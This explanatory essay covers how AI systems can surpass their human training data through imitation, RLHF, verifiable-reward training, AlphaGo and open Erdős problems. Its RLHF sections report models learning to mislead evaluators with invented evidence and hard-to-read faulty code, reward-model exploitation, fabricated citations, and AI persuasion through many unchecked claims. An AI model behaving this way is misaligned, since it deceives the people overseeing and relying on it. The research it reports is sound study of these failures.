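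$$J_R(\hat\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_{\text{expert}})\quad\text{for every } R\in\mathcal C$$

Suppose the class contains two preferences, one for short routes and one for sparing the vase. The diagonal is shorter than the expert's route but riskier for the vase, so a conservative learner can't take it. The learner can take a curve round the vase, which is shorter than the expert's route and just as safe. Adding a preference for staying off the carpet may rule out the curve as well. As the class grows, the learner has to copy the expert more and more closely.

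Christiano chose the conservative version because he didn't trust goal inference to judge behaviour very different from the expert's. The drawback is that a person must be able to do the task in much the same way before the system can. The system can therefore do better than people only if the demonstrations are improved, for instance by giving the demonstrator AI assistants.

The guarantee also depends on telling good behaviour from bad. Christiano considers a system that learns by fooling a classifier, a program trained to distinguish the system's behaviour from a person's. The classifier might easily distinguish a won chess game from a lost one but not a good move from a bad one. A system that imitated single moves could then play badly without the classifier detecting it. He suggests having both the person and the system explain each step, which would give the classifier more information.

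How freely a learner departs from the demonstrations can probably vary by task. A robot that picks up cubes can depart from them liberally, since a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. Near people or fragile objects, it makes more sense to depart from them only where the learner has good evidence about what the person wants.

### Asking about what was left out

One way to get that evidence is to ask for it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person didn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

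Their model shows why. A demonstration $\tau$ has measurable features $\phi_i(\tau)$, such as its distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight $\theta_i$, which is how much the person cares about it, and an attention level $\beta_i$, which is how consistently the person acted on it. The probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects behaviour. Full attention to a worthless feature and no attention to an important one both make the product zero, so the demonstrations look the same. This is again the problem of separating planner from reward, for a single feature.

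People tend to hold steady whatever they are controlling, so the method looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. To decide how much variation counts as a lot, Merker and colleagues simulate robots that do or don't try to control each feature. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the feature it asked about. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, this usually recovered the intended reward faster than asking about random features.

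They also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour, or heard an explanation of which feature the robot was uncertain about. On a scale where the range of possible rewards is 1, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 with the explanation and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. This small improvement depended on the extra weight. When the researchers gave every demonstration equal weight, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When they applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

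Participants didn't find the explanations less tiring to work with, and didn't clearly prefer them. Five favoured the explanation, five favoured watching the robot, and two favoured no guidance. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the method can find the gaps in real people's demonstrations.

Variation can also be a misleading sign of what people care about. If a joystick forces everyone onto nearly the same path, the distance to the vase hardly varies, and the method could wrongly count this as careful control. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters at all before requesting more demonstrations. Here, it would only have to ask whether to keep away from the vase.

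## Learning from people's judgements

Developers can also show people a system's own attempts and ask which is better. Someone who can't cook can still tell which of two soups tastes better, so people's judgements can reveal competence that their demonstrations would not.

The judge doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a person writes a good summary of an article one time in five, but picks the good one 80% of the time when comparing a good summary with a bad one. If this person writes two drafts and keeps the one they prefer, the chance of getting a good summary rises from 20% to about 30%. With sixteen drafts compared in a knockout tournament, it reaches 71%. Few people would write that many drafts, but a language model can do it in seconds.

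Having a judge choose the best of several draft summaries works only if some of the drafts are good and the judge's mistakes are more or less random. A judge who always prefers a certain kind of bad summary will pick it more often as the number of drafts grows.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to predict the judge's choices, so that people don't have to read every draft. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train language models to summarise posts from Reddit. The method works as follows:

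1. Developers train a base model on human-written examples of the task, which is ordinary imitation.
2. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and people choose the better of two.
3. The reward model, a copy of the first model altered to produce a single number, learns to predict these choices.
4. The first model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

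Developers can then collect comparisons of the new outputs and repeat the last three steps.

T-REX learned from ranked robot demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, and the reward model uses it too. If two outputs score $r_1$ and $r_0$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_0)= \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_0)}}$$

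In one of the Reddit posts, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first ever date, at the beach. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He summarised the post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which is misleading. A model trained with feedback wrote that he was going on his first ever date and cycling to the beach. Suppose the reward model gives his summary 0.5 and the model's summary 1.5. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the model's summary. If the person does prefer it, the loss (minus the logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.31. If the person prefers his summary, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores.

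During reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model that only imitated people, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores may be meaningless. The policy that maximises this reward on average is

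$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the imitator writes an excellent summary 1% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, the excellent one scores 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds of an excellent summary rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, raising its probability from 1% to 60%. Lowering the temperature would have eliminated excellent summaries, because they were rare. But if their probability had started at exactly zero, this formula would have left it at zero.

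### Preferred to the original authors

The Reddit users had added summaries to their own posts, and the researchers kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Paid labellers made nearly 65,000 comparisons for training. In the final test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the one written by the Reddit user. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion parameters and had been trained with feedback. For a model ten times that size that had only imitated the users' summaries, the figure was 43%.

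A perfect imitator of the people who wrote the reference summaries, sampled at temperature 1, would win about half of its comparisons with them. The larger model did slightly worse, even though it was sampled at temperature 0, which might have cancelled some of the writers' errors. After training with feedback, a much smaller model wrote summaries that labellers preferred to those of the people it had first learned from. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

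The Reddit users were fairly easy to beat, though. They were summing up their own posts, mostly about relationships, and probably weren't trying very hard. The researchers had no comparable set of summaries by the labellers, so the result doesn't show that the model wrote better than the people who judged it. They also couldn't afford to spend the same thousands of hours collecting good demonstrations, which might have produced a much better imitator.

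Human-written reference summaries can be poor. On a set of news articles, labellers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article.

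Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to instructions of all kinds. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had also written, and ranked model outputs for 33,000. They ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs to compare. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

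Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The more relevant comparison is with a copy of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. The same team supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings, so the contractors' judgements added something that imitating their answers had not. But InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as the demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

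The Reddit experiment meets the first of the five standards for exceeding a source, which is to exceed the average contributor. It doesn't establish the second, because the model was compared with thousands of different authors, not with the best of them. The main InstructGPT results compare models with one another, so they don't directly show that any of the five standards was met. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time, so training on feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will do better than people.

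### Persuaders against experts

A more recent experiment compared AI with people who were trying much harder. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), volunteers discussed a British policy question by text with an AI system or a person trying to change their mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

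AI also did better than professional canvassers at raising money. Volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Training on human judgements may have contributed to this, since people who judge answers presumably reward convincing ones, but the experiment can't show how much. The AI systems were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers train in several ways. The paper describes no training for persuasion. The researchers steered the models with written instructions, which for policy questions told them to persuade by providing information.

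Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI. On this task, AI beat well-prepared experts, a comparison that resembles the third standard, a contributor at their best. But we don't know whether any of these experts contributed to the models' training data, and they had to compose every message on the spot.

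The people being persuaded in the experiment were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A model rewarded for changing people's minds would probably learn to make more claims, with little pressure to make them true. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the transcripts, partly because records of how much each conversation changed someone's mind could be used to train persuasion models.

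### When convincing answers are wrong

Feedback training optimises for what the reward model scores highly, which may not be what people like. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by optimising summaries more and more strongly against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually people liked higher-scoring summaries less. The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 63% of the time.

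Developers can catch such failures by reading the outputs. The problem is harder when people like an output because they can't see what is wrong with it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references. People can tell whether an answer's references are real only by checking them, and the usual process of collecting preferences skips that laborious step.

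Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how this affects evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which was similar to how their evaluators checked code.

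They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program. The judges approved of the outputs from after the training 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were barely more accurate.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
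|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the first kind of training, the readers' error rate was above 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers.

The models had learned to make errors harder to find. Before the training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence, such as statistics, more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that a student had time to write. In one case, such a program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58% but failed the student's first test.

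Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so the readers could not finish it in three minutes, and they were already wrong more than 40% of the time before the training. Evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the errors. But the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the arguments from the model trained with it still fooled the readers. The models were also small by current standards. A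 stronger model might argue for wrong answers less often, but it could also do so more convincingly.

### Hurried judges and shared shortcuts

Evaluators, like demonstrators, don't always do their best, and much of their work gives them little reason to be careful. Wen and colleagues note that public chatbot ratings often come from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a comparison. Even trained labellers often disagree. In the Reddit project, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though this rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. They evidently missed things in their first judgements that they could see with more effort.

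A lot of this disagreement seems to be random. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and discarding the labellers who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward model. Random carelessness is fairly harmless because it weakens the signal without reversing it. If attentive judges would prefer one output 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of 2.2. If they choose at random in a quarter of cases, the preference rate drops to 80% and the difference to 1.4, but the better output still scores higher.

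Errors made in haste do more damage when everyone makes the same ones. Judges in a hurry may all favour the longer or more confident answer, and the reward model then learns this as a preference. High agreement doesn't rule out such a shared bias, because people who take the same shortcut also agree. In the InstructGPT project, labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the test agreed 77% of the time.

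Pay can distort judgements too. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes one reason to rush. They also repeated a standard comparison in most batches to check whether labellers' preferences drifted over the months, and found little change. This check would probably have revealed a slow decline in care across the group, but not tiredness at the end of a shift.

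Wen and colleagues paid their programming students according to whether their verdicts were correct and how confident they said they were. A student who claimed to be certain earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. Answering "50%" always earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by honestly answering 50%. The researchers chose these payments to discourage 50% answers, and they warn that the stated confidence isn't a true probability. Students know how unsure they are, but such a scheme hides that information, which a reward model could have used.

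### Working out what the evaluator saw

Developers can improve judgements by delaying them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback with simulated hindsight. In the persuasion experiment, time alone reduced the AI's effect on people's views from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Developers can also give evaluators AI assistance.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest leaving evaluators' judgements as they are and interpreting them in light of what the evaluators believed. They discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Ordinary feedback training rewards the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball. But if we know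 that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can conclude that they value grasping, and we can reward the robot for that instead.

In their model, a person values behaviour according to its features. Write $R_i$ for how much the person values feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ for how far the feature is really present, and $\epsilon_i$ for how far the person believes it is. Then

$$\text{true value}=\sum_i\lambda_iR_i,\qquad \text{feedback}=\sum_i\epsilon_iR_i$$

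The learner uses the feedback and the beliefs to work out each $R_i$, and then applies these values to what really happened. Suppose an evaluator rates three programs, all of which work:

| Program | Security flaw | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No flaw | 5 |
| B | Yes | There is a flaw | −15 |
| C | Yes | No flaw | 5 |

Ordinary training would value C as highly as A. Given the evaluator's beliefs, the system can infer from A that a working program is worth 5 and from B that a flaw subtracts 20, so C is worth −15. Without B, the ratings would contain no information about flaws, because the evaluator would never have knowingly rated one. They would even fit an evaluator who liked security flaws. Lang and Forré call a model of beliefs complete when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the value of anything the system could do. A model can be complete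 even if the evaluator makes some mistakes, as here, but usually not if there is a feature the evaluator never notices.

The method requires the learner to know which features the evaluator cares about, what the evaluator believed in each case and what was really there. Anyone who knew that C had a flaw could simply tell the evaluator. Because the learner needs such knowledge, the method is a special case of inferring goals from behaviour, where the learner has to be given some facts about how people make mistakes.

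Lang and Forré accept that nobody could write down an exact model of a person's beliefs. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and is itself complete. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, in the hope that human concepts are simple combinations of those features. This approach might cover flaws that the evaluator can't see and nobody has labelled, but they leave testing it to future work.

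## Improving on human data when results can be checked

Some tasks have results that can be checked without human judgment. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a computer can run a program on test cases, and proof software can verify every step of a formal proof. A confident tone doesn't affect these checks, and they can confirm a proof that no person would have found. A system that started on human data can therefore keep improving after it has surpassed the people it copied. To do so, it needs some successes to learn from, a way to recognise them, and a way to find behaviour that is missing from the data.

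### What bootstrapping requires

Suppose a system makes 64 attempts at a problem, and each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{64}$$

If the success rate is 1%, this chance is about 47%. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance is about 0.6%, and the system would need about 6,400 attempts to raise it to 47%.

Human data help by raising a system's initial success rate. If a proof has 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one that works, a system that chooses at random will finish it once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. A system that has learned from human proofs to choose correctly 80% of the time will finish about 1.2% of its attempts, but at 63% per step it will finish only 0.01%. A fairly modest difference in how well a system imitates can therefore determine whether it succeeds often enough to start improving.

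Errors in the check also matter more when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a system learns from the solutions a check accepts, and the check accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only 0.01% are correct, about 99% of the accepted solutions are wrong.

Rewarding successes only makes a system do more of what it already does occasionally, so finding new behaviour is a separate difficulty. A chess program that never tries a certain sacrifice can't discover that the sacrifice wins. New behaviour has to come from random variation, deliberate search through possibilities, or practice on one problem that changes how the system approaches another.

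### Training on one's own successes

In its simplest form, the loop is to attempt many problems, check the answers and train on the attempts that succeeded. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that require common sense:

1. They gave the model ten questions with written reasoning as examples.
2. The model wrote its own reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions.
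3. They kept the reasoning that had led to correct answers.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on this reasoning, used the copy to write more, and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped improving.

The model eventually stopped solving new problems in this loop, because its failed attempts added nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then added this reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had come up with it unaided.

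| Method | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with examples of reasoning but no training | 36.6% |
| GPT-J trained on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times as large, trained on the answers alone | 73.0% |

People score about 89% on these questions, so the model didn't overtake them. But in a small test, crowd workers tended to prefer the model's reasoning to human-written explanations for the same questions. Zelikman and colleagues think this reflects how hard it is to get good explanations from people, which is the problem of unexpressed competence. They don't conclude that the model reasons as well as a person.

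Keeping only the successes has the same effect as asking a chess model for a game that White wins. Suppose a model has two methods, a poor one that works 10% of the time and a good one that works 60% of the time, and uses the good one in only 1% of attempts. Each round multiplies the odds of the good method by six, so its share of attempts grows from 1% to 6%, 27%, 69% and then 93%. Over these four rounds, the model's success rate rises from about 10% to 56%.

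In an experiment with addition, practice on easy problems also raised a model's success rate on hard ones that it would rarely have solved by luck. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and did even worse with longer ones. When it trained without hints, it generally stayed poor at each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. In a version with hints and longer training sums, it solved many sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any it had trained on.

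The loop still needs a reasonably capable starting model and a reliable way to check answers. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. When each question has five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, so some bad reasoning passes the check. Raising the temperature to get more varied attempts let more bad reasoning through. The answer key can also be questionable. One question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, but the key accepts only the train station.

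### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind presented in 2016, is the classic case of a system that started by copying people and then overtook them. It began with a network that learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions and got 57% of the moves right. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, with the result of each game as the reward. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network. The full program also searched through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

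However, the network trained to imitate people was better at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's search to examine than the stronger copy trained further by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's researchers thought this was because people choose among a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, a search looked ahead and usually found something better than the network's own first choice. The network then learned to imitate the search and to predict who would win, which made the next search stronger. This resembles Arbital's proposal to imitate a person who has help from AI assistants, except that the program took the place of both the person and the assistants. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had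 defeated Lee.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first day of training. Any move that differs from the professional's counts as a prediction error, even if it is better, so a program that plays better than people will often score worse at predicting them.

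Go suits this approach unusually well. A program that plays against itself wins about half of its games no matter how weak it is, so it always has successes to learn from. The winner is clear from the rules, and the search can try any legal move, including moves no person would consider.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model working on a mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent, so its starting success rate matters more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek instructed the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each between specified markers.

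The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to following the format. A correct result meant matching a known answer in mathematics or passing tests in programming. DeepSeek avoided reward models for this training because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning leads to outputs that exploit flaws in those models.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the training signal for that attempt was

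$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, if only one attempt is correct, it gets about 3.9 and the others get about −0.26. If half are correct, the correct ones get 1 and the others get −1. If none are correct, every attempt's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

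R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human contestant's score. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, with more checking and more attempts at other approaches. At one stage it began using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, so some of the improvement depended on the higher limit.

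DeepSeek's explanation is a version of the ceiling argument, with the added claim that copying human reasoning keeps a model from exploring better ways to reason that people don't use. R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics without human demonstrations at this stage. But showing that demonstrations would have held it back would require comparing it with a model that got the same training after first learning from human-written demonstrations.

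The base model had already learned from a lot of human text, which presumably included many people explaining solutions and correcting themselves. Its 15.6% score on AIME came from that text. If it had the same chance on every problem, 16 attempts would include a correct one 93% of the time, so it began with plenty of successes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1-Zero's ability as coming from pre-training followed by reinforcement learning. It also notes that the reasoning problems used in training came from unknown sources.

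DeepSeek went back to more human-like reasoning for R1, the model it released for general use, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples in a conversational style and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems, which is some evidence that human habits of expression limit reasoning, though apparently not by much.

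### Adding ability or concentrating it

Researchers disagree about whether training like R1-Zero's, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using the ones it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

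Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 5% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in mathematics, programming and questions about images, comparing models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given more, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

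Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning for the hardest school-level problems each model had solved, 25 per model. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its problems, and the trained model gave valid reasoning for 23. Programs are also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Raising the trained models' temperature to make their attempts more varied helped a little but didn't close the gap.

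Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the base model's own most likely solutions, although they checked only two competition problems. They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. By contrast, a model trained on R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating a stronger source did add something.

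Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia replied with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so ProRL is better evidence of what long training can add to a model taught by a stronger one than of what it can add to a model trained only on human text.

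The 2026 studies make the two results look more compatible. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but as training continued, more problems became unsolvable than became solvable. The gains don't show in a total score because the losses are larger. Training only on problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it.

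*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when a model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives another more often. Sampling is probably part of the reason. If a model finds the right answer in 2% of attempts, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, training on other problems may make the model more likely to give its most common answers. The paper's method protects problems where the correct answer is less common, but it can only preserve what the base model could already do. To go further, the paper recommends methods such as using a stronger teacher, gradually increasing difficulty, or adding search or tools.

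*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR training narrows a model's solutions to a few rigid patterns. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changes what models write without reshaping their internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. Both findings fit the view that RLVR mostly concentrates existing ability, though the second study covers only arithmetic.

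How much of this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so any base model would eventually write any proof if given enough attempts. An untrained Go network likewise gives some probability to every legal move. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating the world's best, and it is not helpful to describe that as only concentrating what was there at the start. A limit of 256 attempts is more meaningful because people can make that many in practice. A model that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in two has gained something substantial.

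Someone who can verify answers automatically may prefer the base model's wider range, but a patient with a medical question gets one answer and can't run a checker on 256 of them.

### Problems nobody had solved

Results on open mathematical problems are better evidence that models can go beyond what people have done, because no complete solution exists to copy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, made up of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and interest. For each one, a model had 72 hours and $300 to write a proof or disproof that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, would accept.

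Four of the five models tested solved none of the 68 problems. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
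| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In the best examples previously found, the largest number was about 22% of $2^n$. Astra proved that this fraction can be made as small as one likes.

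These solutions meet the hardest of the five standards for exceeding a source, which is to do something no person has done. They were also rare. All 172 other completed attempts, which were at different problems in the set, failed, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

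By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released together on 6 October, most written by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count claims about 372 open problems out of roughly 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems tried.

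These claims vary in reliability. About 42% of the results came with Lean proofs, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Even a valid Lean proof may not show that the original question was answered, because the formal statement may not match it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where AI agents sometimes produced valid proofs of wrongly translated problems.

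Determining what imitation contributed is much harder. Commercial developers train their models on human text, people's judgements and problems with checkable answers, then let the models search for hours. To separate these contributions, someone would have to test the base model with the same budget, and a model with the same reinforcement learning but less human mathematics in its training data. Epoch AI's test compares only finished models, so we don't know whether Astra's base model would have found any of the five solutions in thousands of attempts.

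A solution to an unsolved problem also doesn't necessarily contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment to known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell this from a new idea. Their agents could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, though in a similar benchmark access to papers made no difference to accuracy. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The AI seems to have combined knowledge that different people hold, on a much larger scale than in the experiments with invented facts.

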